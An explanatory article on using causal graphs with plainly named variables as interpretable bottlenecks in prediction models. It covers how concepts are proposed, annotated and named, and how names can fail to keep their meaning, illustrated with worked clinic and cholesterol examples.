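# Causal graphs with variables named in plain language as an interpretable bottleneck for model predictions

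## Background: concepts, causal graphs and bottlenecks

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. In machine learning, a bottleneck is a narrow stage in the middle of a model that all information used for the prediction must pass through. Some AI systems use a causal graph as a bottleneck. They estimate the values of a few variables with ordinary names ("smoker", "bronchitis") from an input such as an x-ray or a patient's record, then follow the arrows to compute a prediction from those values. Most neural networks are opaque models, which engineers train to predict the outcome directly from the input, with no named variables in between.

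People want named variables so that they can inspect and correct a model's predictions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gives the example of a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with the help of a model. She may want to check whether the model judged the space between the bones to be too narrow. If the model has found a bone spur that she can see is an artefact of the image, she may also want to remove the spur from the model's findings and see how the grade changes.

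An auditor wants something similar, but for the model's behaviour in general. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that looks at photographs of people and decides who is a doctor. An auditor would want to know whether it uses gender or race. Changing the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about this, but changing a variable named "gender" could show whether the classifier uses gender. This test works only if the variable really represents gender and the model has no other way of picking gender up, and both conditions are hard to meet.

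### Concepts and the concept bottleneck model

A concept is a variable in the model that the model's builders intend to represent something a person can name. Its name is the words they attach to it. The target is the outcome the system has to predict. Training also requires annotations, which give a value for each concept in each example and come from a person or another model.

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A function *g* turns the input *x* into concept values, and a function *f* turns the concept values into a prediction of the target:

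ŷ = f(g(x))

The second function has no access to *x*, so it can use only information that comes through the concepts. Koh and colleagues named this design and showed that converting an ordinary network takes little work. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a training penalty for each unit that differs from its annotation. The model needs no annotations after training. Their medical test used 36,369 examples from a knee x-ray collection, with ten concepts that radiologists use (such as bone spurs, joint space narrowing and calcification) and a severity grade from 0 to 3 as the target.

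Two groups had already built models of this sort in 2009, one for recognising faces and one for identifying animals, but opaque networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the design for modern networks and concentrated on editing the model's concept estimates, which the earlier work had not explored. When they replaced the estimates of only two concepts with values a radiologist had recorded, the typical error fell from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. They did not test the model with a radiologist using it, and left the question of how well the two would do together to human studies. Editing also made one version of the model slightly worse, even though they gave it the true values. They had trained that version with little weight on getting the concepts right.

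Koh and colleagues also tried reading the concepts out of an ordinary network after training, by fitting a simple linear readout, called a probe, to its inner layers. On the x-rays, the probes' estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' values, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe would not give the radiologist a way to correct a concept, since it is unclear how to change the network's representation of that concept without changing anything else.

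The same problem arises if the builders add a side channel, a route by which the input reaches the prediction without passing through the concepts. They may have good reason to add one, since a list of ten concepts can easily miss something useful. But after the radiologist strikes out the bone spur, the prediction may still depend on it through the side channel.

### Causal graphs and interventions

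The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the formal theory of causal graphs to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Econometricians contributed systems of equations for cause and effect in the 1930s and 1940s. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, combined diagrams and equations in the form that most work on bottlenecks now uses.

A small example will serve throughout:

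smoking → bronchitis → breathlessness

Suppose that 60% of smokers have bronchitis and 30% of other people do, and that breathlessness affects 80% of people with bronchitis and 10% of people without it. These numbers are illustrative. They match part of MultiBUGS's *Asia*, a worked example for a statistics program, which in turn takes them from a fictitious chest clinic that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter invented in 1988. To find how often smokers are breathless, add up the two ways it can happen, with bronchitis and without:

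P(breathless | smoker) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

P(breathless | non-smoker) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

A structural causal model is a causal graph plus a function for each variable, Vᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), which sets Vᵢ from its direct causes PAᵢ (its "parents") and from outside influences Uᵢ that the graph leaves out. For bronchitis, Uᵢ could be a random number between 0 and 1. A smoker gets bronchitis if the number is below 0.6, and a non-smoker if it is below 0.3.

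An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. Pearl represents it by replacing that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. On the diagram, this removes the arrows that point into the variable. Setting bronchitis to "present" removes the arrow from smoking, and 80% of both smokers and non-smokers are then breathless. Setting it to "absent" makes both figures 10%. The earlier gap between 52% and 31% disappears in both cases because bronchitis is the only route from smoking to breathlessness in this graph.

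Setting a variable differs from observing it. In this chain, the probability of breathlessness is 0.8 whether a doctor finds bronchitis in a patient or an experimenter causes it. But the two cases differ in what they imply about smoking, the cause of bronchitis. If half the population smokes, finding bronchitis raises the probability that the patient is a smoker from 0.5 to 0.67, while causing bronchitis in an experiment leaves it at 0.5.

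The result also depends on which variables the graph includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines "direct cause" relative to a set of variables, and leaving out an arrow is as much an assumption as drawing one. In the full version of the fictitious clinic example, smoking also causes lung cancer, in 10% of smokers and 1% of others, and lung cancer causes breathlessness. Leaving tuberculosis aside, the clinic's figures imply that with bronchitis set to "absent", 16% of smokers would still be breathless, against about 11% of non-smokers, a difference that someone reasoning from the three-variable chain would miss.

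### Why data often leave an arrow's direction open

Causal discovery means working out a causal graph from data, background knowledge or both. Data alone often cannot determine the full graph, and more data of the same kind does not help.

If both arrows in the chain are reversed, so that breathlessness causes bronchitis and bronchitis causes smoking, the graph is medically absurd but still fits the data perfectly. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, use Bayes' law to show why. The probability of two things together is the same whichever comes first in the calculation. In a population where half the people smoke, the forward chain gives the share who smoke, have bronchitis and are breathless as 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. Going backwards, 41.5% of people are breathless, 86.7% of those have bronchitis, and two thirds of people with bronchitis smoke, so the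 product is again 0.24. The two calculations also agree for every other combination. A third graph, in which bronchitis causes both smoking and breathlessness, fits equally well.

Graphs that imply the same pattern of dependence and independence are Markov equivalent, and the set of all such graphs is a Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl give a test for equivalence that needs only the diagrams. Two graphs are equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same collisions. A collision occurs where arrows from two variables point to a third and the first two are not themselves joined. The chain, its reversal and the fork have the same links and no collisions, so they are equivalent. The only other graph with these two links, smoking → bronchitis ← breathlessness, has a collision. It implies that smokers and non-smokers are breathless equally often, but the rates are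 0.52 and 0.31, so the data can therefore rule out this graph.

The three survivors agree about every observation and disagree about what happens when somebody acts. Suppose a perfect cure sets bronchitis to "absent" for everyone:

| Graph | Smokers after the cure | Breathless after the cure |
|---|---|---|
| smoking → bronchitis → breathlessness | 50% | 10% |
| smoking ← bronchitis ← breathlessness | 36% | 42% |
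| smoking ← bronchitis → breathlessness | 36% | 10% |

Data can sometimes fix every arrow. This is possible, under some further assumptions, if the variables are continuous, the effects are linear and the random disturbances do not follow a bell curve. Certain non-linear relationships also reveal the direction. These exceptions do not help with yes-or-no concepts like "bronchitis". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, data on discrete variables can only identify the equivalence class unless one makes extra assumptions about the functions. The same limit applies when effects are linear and disturbances follow a bell curve. *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) gives an example with a chain of three variables that are not measured directly. The data establish which variables are neighbours and rule out that both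 arrows point into the middle one, but they leave both arrows undirected. Hidden common causes add further candidates to the class.

In practice, finding the direction of a link takes knowledge from outside the data. This can come from an experiment or, given a few standard assumptions, from the order of events in time. Often the variables' names are enough. Any reader who knows what "smoking" and "bronchitis" mean can orient the arrow between them, and a language model might do the same. *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts* (2023) treats the model as a function that takes the names or short descriptions of two variables and returns a direction for the link between them. Since the answers may be wrong, the paper aims to use them to shrink the equivalence class as far as possible while keeping the risk of excluding the true graph below a chosen limit. *Causal Ensemble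 Agent* (2026) gives the language model a smaller role. Several causal-discovery methods propose a direction for a link, and the language model judges from the two variables' names and descriptions which proposal is most plausible.

All of this relies on the names being accurate. If a variable named "bronchitis" actually tracks something else, a language model may orient the variable's arrows incorrectly because it treats the variable as bronchitis.

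### From flat to graph bottlenecks

In the models of Koh and colleagues, every concept points directly to the target and there are no arrows between concepts. This is called a flat bottleneck. Dominici and colleagues object to its assumptions that concepts do not influence one another and that each is a direct cause of the prediction. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, add that a flat bottleneck can mislead readers. If a diagnosis of lung cancer rests on "smoker" and "cough" side by side, someone might conclude that suppressing the cough would lower the risk of cancer.

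In a graph bottleneck, concepts may cause one another, and the model computes its prediction by following the arrows. In the running example, a flat model trained on the true values of "smoker" and "bronchitis" would ignore smoking, since smoking adds no information once bronchitis is known. If a nurse corrected "smoker" from no to yes, the prediction would not change. In a graph bottleneck with no other evidence about the patient's lungs, the same correction raises the estimate for bronchitis from 0.3 to 0.6 and the prediction from 0.31 to 0.52. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which proposes a rival design, acknowledges this advantage of causal graphs but points out that a graph does not show which concepts an expert with little time should check first.

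An arrow in such a model can describe either the model's own computation or the world, and much of the disagreement about these systems comes from confusing the two. Koh and colleagues make only the first claim. In their hypothetical case, swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, so draining the swelling would not help the patient, but correcting the model's estimate of swelling could still improve its prediction. Dominici and colleagues also aim to make the model's reasoning visible, and they accept that a model might predict heart attacks well by going from lung cancer to smoking to heart attack, even though the first arrow is backwards. By contrast, De Felice and colleagues call a model causally reliable only if the structure of its decision-making is consistent with the causal mechanisms of the phenomenon.

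These graphs are small, and their builders fix the variables before the model makes any predictions. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal extends the idea to open-ended graphs whose variables are whole sentences about the world.

### Building one in four steps

De Felice and colleagues automate the whole construction, and their pipeline is a convenient map of the work involved.

1. Find the variables. A language model proposes concepts that bear on the task, and a filter drops those that are too long, too similar to one another or to the target, or absent from the data.
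2. Annotate the data. Where no person has recorded the concept values, a model trained on images and text together estimates how well each concept's name fits each example.
3. Draw the arrows. A search algorithm recovers an equivalence class from the annotated data, and a language model with access to relevant documents then orients each open link or deletes it as spurious.
4. Predict. A neural network reads the input, and the values pass along the graph from causes to effects until they reach the target.

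A team can have human experts supply the concepts and the graph instead of automating those steps. The order of the steps still matters because the search in step 3 uses the annotations from step 2, and an error in those annotations can put an arrow in the wrong place in the graph.

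## How the variables are found, named and annotated

Builders who automate the first two steps, finding the variables and annotating the data, usually follow the procedure for label-free concept bottleneck models, which Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023. "Label-free" means that nobody annotates the concepts by hand. De Felice and colleagues used this procedure on a collection of chest x-rays labeled only for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), so models had to generate all the concepts and their annotations.

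### Listing and filtering

De Felice's team asked GPT-4o to act as an expert and give the features that matter most in recognising a pneumothorax on an x-ray. In the same prompt, they asked for variables associated with the presence or absence of a pneumothorax and for broader categories that include it, all merged into one list.

This prompt contains no instruction to look for causes, so the list can include variables that predict a diagnosis without causing it. For example, a chest drain is a good sign of a pneumothorax, but only because doctors insert one to treat it. A broader category such as "lung disease" is even less suitable for a causal graph, since a pneumothorax is a lung disease by definition and neither causes the other. The later search for arrows is limited to the variables on the list.

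The filters rely on CXR-CLIP, a medical version of a model called CLIP. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a vector (a list of numbers), and its training pushes a picture and its caption towards vectors that point the same way. Cosine similarity measures how well two vectors line up: 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. De Felice and colleagues dropped a concept if

- its name ran to more than 50 characters,
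- its similarity to the target's name or to another concept was above 0.9, or
- its similarity to every training image was below 0.2.

The third test is lenient, because a concept passes if a single image scores above 0.2. It also measures how close a phrase is to an image, which doesn't establish that the image shows what the phrase describes. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) examined the lists that three published systems used for photographs of birds. After filtering, the lists still contained "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "loud, rasping voice". The first two have nothing to do with birds. The third does, but a photograph can't show a voice, so a variable with that name must be tracking something else in the image.

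### From names to annotations

De Felice's team used the same similarity scores to annotate the x-rays. For each concept, they scored every x-ray against the concept's name, then split the scores into a high group ("present") and a low group ("absent") with a clustering method called 2-means. Suppose five x-rays score 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.31 and 0.33 for "rib fracture". The method marks the last two as fractures. It would do the same if none of the five patients had a broken rib, because it always splits the scores into two groups.

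The finished model's predictions matched the annotations about 75% of the time, averaged over the concepts and the target. The concept annotations came from CXR-CLIP, and the x-rays had no radiologist's findings for these concepts to check them against, so the experiment doesn't show how often CXR-CLIP was right.

Other systems obtain annotations differently. The original label-free model keeps the raw similarity scores and trains a network to reproduce them. LaBo, another of the three bird systems, skips that training and predicts the target directly from the scores. VLG-CBM, the third, uses Grounding DINO, a model that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes in an image, so its builders can discard doubtful detections. The simplest method is to ask a question-answering model whether the concept appears in each image.

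### How well model-made annotations match expert ones

Debole and colleagues checked three of these annotators on image collections that already had reference annotations. Shapes3d holds computer-drawn scenes, with 42 concepts for colour, size and shape. CelebA holds photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses" and "wavy hair". CUB holds photographs of 200 kinds of bird, with 112 concepts such as "striped wing". To test annotation separately from the choice of concepts, they gave every annotator the collection's own list of concepts.

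They measured precision (how many of the concepts an annotator marks as present really are present) and recall (how many of the concepts really present it finds), averaged over concepts. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

| Annotator | Drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
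| LLaVA (asked yes or no) | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

Grounding DINO comes close to the reference on birds, but on drawn shapes fewer than one in five of its positive answers is correct. This spread matters more than any one figure because the procedure is meant for builders who have no reference annotations, and they would not know which of these situations applied.

The poor results on drawn shapes are surprising, because colours and shapes are easy. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes look too unlike the photographs on which the annotators trained. The names probably contribute too, because the list separates "azure" from "blue" and "slightly big object" from "big object". Even a person could not tell a slightly big object from a big one without having seen the whole range of sizes.

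The good results on birds may overstate how well LLaVA annotates from photographs, because the question begins by stating the image's class. For a bird, the class is the species, so LLaVA can answer a question about the wing from learned information about that species, without using the photograph. For faces, the class is the person's gender, which is also the target. If the question states "male", LLaVA can guess the answers for "wearing lipstick" and "mustache" from that word, and the annotations then leak the target.

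CLIP produces scores, so the researchers fitted a small classifier for each concept to convert them into answers. Fitting these classifiers requires known answers, which a builder without annotations would not have.

These annotators were modest models even in early 2025, and CLIP dates from 2021. Debole and colleagues say that larger models would probably do better, but they point to the cost, since asking 39 questions about each of 25,000 training photographs of faces already makes 975,000 questions. Their figures are best read as a warning about the systems built by then, not as a limit on what a current model could do.

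Models often predict their targets well despite bad annotations, so target scores may not reveal the problem. On the drawn shapes, where the target was whether the scene contained a red pill, a bottleneck trained on the reference annotations had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.99 for both the target and its concepts. The label-free model scored 0.96 for the target but only 0.31 for its concepts. On faces, the label-free model predicted the target better than the reference-trained model (0.99 to 0.95), but its concepts were much worse (0.41 to 0.75).

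The concept scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. The study describes them as areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing gets 0.5, but the model trained on CLIP's scores is consistently below that, which is difficult to believe. The scores are safer to use as a ranking, in which the model trained on reference annotations came first on all three collections. A good score for the target was weak evidence that a model's concepts were good.

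### Variables that nobody lists

A filter can only remove bad concepts, so if the language model never mentions bronchitis, no later step of the procedure will check for it.

In the running example, if half the population smokes, a model given only whether a patient smokes can predict breathlessness correctly for at most 60.5% of people. It reaches that limit by predicting breathlessness for smokers, which is right 52% of the time, and no breathlessness for everyone else, which is right 69% of the time. If it were given whether the patient has bronchitis instead, the limit would be 85.5%.

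De Felice and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on data simulated from the full version of the fictitious clinic, with noise added to the inputs. With every concept available, flat bottlenecks predicted breathlessness with about 71% accuracy, the same as an opaque model. When the team removed every concept except smoking, the accuracy of the flat bottlenecks fell to between 56% and 59%, while the team's own graph bottleneck stayed at 70.8%.

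The graph bottleneck stayed accurate in that last result because its design lets extra information from the input influence each step of the calculation. This makes gaps in the list of variables harder to detect. A builder using the flat model would notice the drop in accuracy and look for the missing variables, but one using the graph model would see almost no drop, and the diagram would show smoking as the only cause of breathlessness.

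Omitting a variable can also put false arrows in the graph. In the clinic example, smoking causes both bronchitis and lung cancer, so the two diseases occur together more often than they would by chance. If "smoker" is missing from the list, that association remains in the data, and a search algorithm that assumes no hidden common causes has to draw an arrow between the two diseases to account for it. The algorithm in De Felice's pipeline makes this assumption, and the paper leaves hidden common causes to future work.

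All of this follows from relying on the variables a language model happens to propose. Other methods search for variables inside a trained network, in the raw data, or in the pattern of the measurements.

### Extracting concepts from a trained model

A trained network already represents many features of its inputs, but not in a form people can read. A sparse autoencoder can separate these features. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which may be active at a time. Each unit then tends to respond to one recurring pattern. Debole and colleagues describe Discover-then-Name, which builds a bottleneck from such units and uses CLIP to name each one.

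The variables no longer depend on a language model's list, so this approach can find features that nobody would have thought to write down. But the builder can't choose the vocabulary. A hospital that wants "joint space narrowing" among its concepts has to hope that one of the units corresponds to it. The results are also hard to check. Debole and colleagues left Discover-then-Name out of their comparison because it cannot work from a fixed list, and without one they had no reference annotations to check its results against.

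Naming comes last on this route, and a useful variable can still be given the wrong name. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*, give an example from outside neural networks. They took twelve signals recorded during a car journey, hid six of the names, and applied methods that other researchers had developed for naming the parts of a network. One of the hidden signals was longitudinal acceleration, the car's speeding up and slowing down along the road. A method that shows a language model a sample of the readings and asks for an explanation produced the name "pitch rate" for this signal and for another hidden one. A second method produced "front left wheel speed" for it and for three other signals. The language model gave plausible names based on what cars usually measure, and the readings had little influence on its answers.

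### Proposing factors from raw text

Chenxi Liu, Yongqiang Chen and colleagues, in *Discovery of the Hidden World with Large Language Models* (2024), still use a language model to propose variables, but they show it the data and test its proposals. Suppose the target is the score that a reviewer gives a product. The language model reads a sample of reviews with their scores, proposes factors that might explain the differences in score, and writes rules for judging each factor. A language model then applies the rules to every review, which turns the text into a table of values. A causal-discovery algorithm keeps the factors that still carry information about the score once the others are known. The method then gives the language model the reviews that these factors explain worst and asks it to propose new ones.

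This loop addresses the problem of the missing variable most directly, because a gap in the list shows up as a set of badly explained examples. But it can only find variables that appear in the text. If no reviewer mentions the price, the model has no basis for proposing it. The test also depends on the quality of the annotations, which again come from a model. If the language model annotates a real cause inaccurately, that cause will appear irrelevant and the algorithm will drop it.

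### Naming variables from their place in the graph

The procedures so far fix the names first, and De Felice's pipeline then uses them to help orient the arrows. CausalBridge, which Zhang and colleagues propose, instead recovers a graph from the measurements without reading any names, then uses a variable's position in the graph to work out what to call it. This naming step needs a few names to start from.

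For signals recorded over time, such as those from the car, a search algorithm builds the graph by looking at pairs of consecutive moments and keeping only arrows that run forward in time. Questionnaires need a different method because nobody directly measures the variables of interest, such as "anxiety". A hidden common cause produces a pattern in the correlations between its effects. If one hidden factor drives four answers with strengths 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlation between any two answers is the product of their strengths. Multiplying the correlation of answers 1 and 3 by that of answers 2 and 4 gives 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024. Multiplying the correlation of answers 1 and 4 by that of answers 2 and 3 gives the same result, 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024. Direct influences among the answers would not normally produce this equality. The algorithm for questionnaires tests for a general version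 of it and adds a hidden variable where the test succeeds.

**The constraints.** Every variable *v* then gets a vector *e*ᵥ in the space that a text model uses for the meanings of phrases. The vectors have to satisfy four conditions:

- *Generation:* *e*ᵥ = *g*ᵥ(vectors of *v*'s direct causes) + *r*ᵥ, where *g*ᵥ is a learned function and *r*ᵥ is whatever the causes leave unexplained.
- *Independence:* if *a* and *b* are independent given a set of variables *S*, their vectors have similarity 0 once the part due to *S* is taken out.
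- *Dependence:* otherwise, that similarity matches the strength of the dependence in the data.
- *Anchoring:* if the name of *v* is known, *e*ᵥ is the vector of that name and stays fixed.

No set of vectors satisfies all these conditions exactly on real data, so the program adds up the squared violations and adjusts the unknown vectors to make the total small. It checks the middle two conditions only for an empty *S* and for the variables' direct causes. A further term pulls each unknown vector towards ordinary English phrases and towards the named variables it correlates with most.

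A language model names the variable from its finished vector and a text description of its neighbours and strongest correlations. In the car example, the graph showed the unidentified signal between vertical acceleration and pitch rate, and unrelated to the steering angle. The phrases nearest to its vector were "heading angle" and "lateral acceleration", both wrong, but the language model named it "longitudinal acceleration".

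The method depends on the assumption that variables with related meanings have related measurements, which is often but not always true. For example, smoking and asbestos exposure both damage the lungs, so their names have related meanings. But in a population where they occurred independently, the second condition would push their vectors apart.

To test the system, Zhang and colleagues took data whose names they knew and hid 20%, 50%, 75% or 90% of them, leaving the measurements in place. The data came from six simulated robot arms, three real robot logs, ten drives of one car and five published questionnaires. A name counted as correct if, of all the true names in the same system, the right one was closest to it in meaning. Copying a name that was already visible therefore scored nothing. The table gives the share of correct names for CausalBridge, then for the best of five rival methods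 at that level, with no graph supplied to any of them:

| Variables | 20% hidden | 50% hidden | 75% hidden | 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arms | 8%, 8% | 14%, 6% | 14%, 3% | 5%, 3% |
| Real robot logs | 42%, 17% | 30%, 11% | 20%, 7% | 12%, 12% |
| Car signals | 80%, 0% | 37%, 17% | 24%, 8% | 22%, 12% |
| Questionnaire items | 12%, 8% | 10%, 6% | 6%, 4% | 3%, 2% |
| Hidden factors | 54%, 37% | 49%, 32% | 39%, 20% | 24%, 14% |

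CausalBridge beats the other methods in almost every comparison, but it gets most of the names wrong when half are hidden. The 80% for the car is based on only about two hidden signals per drive. The figures for hidden factors make all the methods look better than they are, because there are few names to choose from. One of the questionnaires has only three factors, so a random choice would be right a third of the time. These figures also compare slightly different tasks, since CausalBridge names the factors it found, while the other methods name the published ones.

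It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from causal structure. For the car, the researchers drew a graph of nine arrows from standard vehicle dynamics. CausalBridge found between one and six arrows per drive, of which at most two matched that graph. Yet it named the signals better with its own graph than with the nine-arrow one (37% against 30% when half the names were hidden). Zhang and colleagues point out that the nine-arrow graph may be a poor guide, since it has the car's speed causing the wheel speeds, whereas the car computes its recorded speed from the wheels. But the result would also make sense if much of the advantage came from plain correlations. On the robot data, when no more than half the names were hidden, naming suffered more if the language model lost the list of strongest correlations than if it lost the vector.

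The simulated arms offer a cleaner test because the simulator's physics gives the true graph. CausalBridge recovered about a quarter of that graph's arrows. When given the true graph, it named 20% of the signals correctly with half hidden, up from 14% with its own graph, so the arrows help somewhat with naming.

The method does not rely on causal structure alone, which the paper suggests may be the one source of information free of human bias. Several sets of vectors can fit the constraints about equally well, so the choice among them depends on the pull towards English phrases and the language model's knowledge. The researchers also trained parts of the system on simulated vehicles with the same twelve kinds of signal as the test car, so the training covered this kind of machine, though not the test drives.

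Some failures come from the data, and any method of this sort would have them. On a straight road the car's speed signals have a correlation of 1.00, so their relations to everything else are identical. CausalBridge gave two of three hidden speed signals the same name. On a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress, it found nine hidden factors where the published key has three, and three of the nine mixed anxiety with stress. CausalBridge can discover a variable that nobody listed, but only if it affects several measured variables. In the clinic, measuring only bronchitis and lung cancer would not be enough to discover smoking.

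## Whether a variable's name keeps its meaning

A concept can match its annotations almost perfectly and still track something other than what its name suggests. Suppose a hospital's model gets "bronchitis" right for 95% of its test patients. The name can still mislead in four ways:

- The model detects something that tends to accompany bronchitis, such as an inhaler in the patient's list of medicines.
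- The model moves to a different setting, such as a clinic that prescribes inhalers mainly for asthma.
- Annotators read the word differently. One counts only long-term bronchitis, while another includes a chest infection that clears up in two weeks.
- The word covers several conditions with different effects, so there is no single answer to what curing "bronchitis" would do.

The accuracy score may not show any of this, because the test patients usually come from the same hospital as the training patients, and the same annotators supplied the values for both.

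### Detecting a stand-in

Much of the evidence on stand-ins comes from the CUB bird photographs. Most CUB concepts describe a body part, so researchers can check whether a model's estimate of "leg color" depends on the leg. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested this with saliency maps, which shade each pixel by how much it affects an output. The shading covered the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg color". *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that such maps often highlighted the bird's eye. Saliency maps are weak evidence by themselves, and Margeloiu's team doubted that existing saliency methods suited concept bottlenecks.

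Covering up part of the photograph is a more direct test. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out the part that a concept names, then an unrelated part, and compared the effects on the concept's value. On a scale from 0 to 1, covering the relevant part of a bird changed the value by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example the model still predicted the colour of a tail that the researchers had covered. For label-free models the two figures were 0.053 and 0.052. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, ran a similar test on label-free models whose concepts came from GPT-4o. When they blanked out the region a concept refers to, the concept's score stayed at 87–90% of its original value.

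Correlation between concepts is part of the explanation. If most birds with a black head also have a black tail, a model can learn tail colour from the head. Raman and colleagues give a bound on how well this can work. Suppose there are *s* clues among the other concepts, each present in at least a share β of the images and each correct at least 1 − α of the time. A model that never uses the part itself can then keep its error rate down to

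α + (1 − β)^*s*

If ten clues occur independently, and each appears in 30% of images and is right 98% of the time, this comes to 0.02 + 0.028, or less than 5%.

The same team also drew artificial scenes in which every position holds a triangle or a square, each chosen independently. Covering the relevant shape changed an ordinary bottleneck's concept value by 0.500, while covering another shape changed it by only 0.052. But for the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector, the changes were 0.380 and 0.355, so correlated data cannot be the only reason a concept responds to irrelevant shapes.

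Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the labels in the bird data also encourage stand-ins. The original annotators recorded what they saw in each photograph. Koh and colleagues then replaced these records with the majority value for each species, so all photographs of a species have the same concept values. A model that recognises the species can therefore score 100% on the concepts without using any of the parts they name. The species-level values match the original annotations in only about 82% of cases. Common models score 95% against the species-level values, so they must be predicting features that many of the photographs do not show.

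To find out which parts a model uses instead, Saralajew's team built one that computes each concept's score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. They trained one copy on the species-level values and another on the values for individual photographs. The table shows how often the deciding patch lay near the right part of the bird, and how accurately each copy predicted its own kind of annotation:

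| Training annotations | Head concepts | Body concepts | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set per species | 80% | 18% | 90% |
| One set per photograph | 59% | 46% | 75% |

The species-level copy often used the head as evidence about the body, wings and tail. A builder who compared only accuracy scores would choose this copy. Annotating each photograph helped, but the patch was still near the right part for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

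People also use indirect evidence. A doctor may suspect bronchitis because a patient smokes, and the guess may be a good one. But if the values for "bronchitis" used to build a causal graph come partly from signs of smoking, the two variables will be related in the annotated data even in a population where smoking has no effect on the lungs. The search algorithm may then draw an arrow between them only because of how the annotator assigned the values.

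### When the setting changes

A model that relies on a stand-in for a variable can be accurate in one setting and much less accurate in another. Suppose the first clinic gives inhalers to 95% of its patients with bronchitis and 5% of the others. A model that predicts bronchitis only when a patient has an inhaler is right 95% of the time. A second clinic gives inhalers to half of its bronchitis patients and, for asthma, to 30% of the others. If 45% of patients have bronchitis, as in the running example with half the population smoking, the model is right 61% of the time there (0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.7). More varied training data make such a drop in accuracy less likely. In the experiments by Raman's team, models that had seen more combinations of concepts gave steadier estimates of a concept when the rest of the image changed.

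The meaning can also shift even if the model detects the variable perfectly. "Smoker" may mostly describe people who smoke two cigarettes a day in one country and twenty in another. A model could identify every smoker in both countries, but the 60% bronchitis rate it learned in one would be wrong in the other.

### Different readings of the same words

The two sets of bird annotations differ partly because the same words can mean different things. "Grey legs" can mean that the species has grey legs or that this photograph shows them. Agreement with the species-level values rises only from 82% to 84% for the annotators' most confident answers, which suggests that uncertainty is not the main problem. Majority voting also removes differences between males and females of a species. Some annotations are mistakes, such as values for the body and tail in a photograph that shows only the head.

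Models that annotate from the same list of names also differ. Besides annotation errors, Debole and colleagues measured how much each learned concept mixed information about several true concepts. A score of 1 means that each learned concept carries information about only one. On photographs of faces, a bottleneck trained on human annotations scored 0.74, and those trained with model annotators scored between 0.21 and 0.39. The mixtures also depended on the annotator. With LLaVA, "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" were especially mixed, while with Grounding DINO the clearest cases were "gray hair" and "pale skin".

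Replacing one annotator with another may change what the variables measure, even though their names stay the same. A new version of the same language model could do the same. If one version annotated the data for the causal search and another supplies the values for predictions, the builder should compare their annotations on the same examples.

### One name for several causes

Accurate detection and agreement about a word still leave the possibility that the word covers things with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a hypothetical example. Researchers conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They do not know that the total has two components: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets differ in how they change the two, so experiments with low-cholesterol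 diets produce conflicting results. The example uses these invented figures:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to "medium". The patient's risk of heart disease becomes 10% if the doctor does this with high HDL and low LDL, and 80% with low HDL and high LDL. The average risk in this population is 48%, so the same instruction could greatly reduce the risk or greatly increase it. Among people observed to have a medium total, 61% have heart disease. That figure depends on the population's mix of HDL and LDL. In this example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other.

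A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would produce one figure for the drug the researchers used and would not show that a different drug could have produced a different figure.

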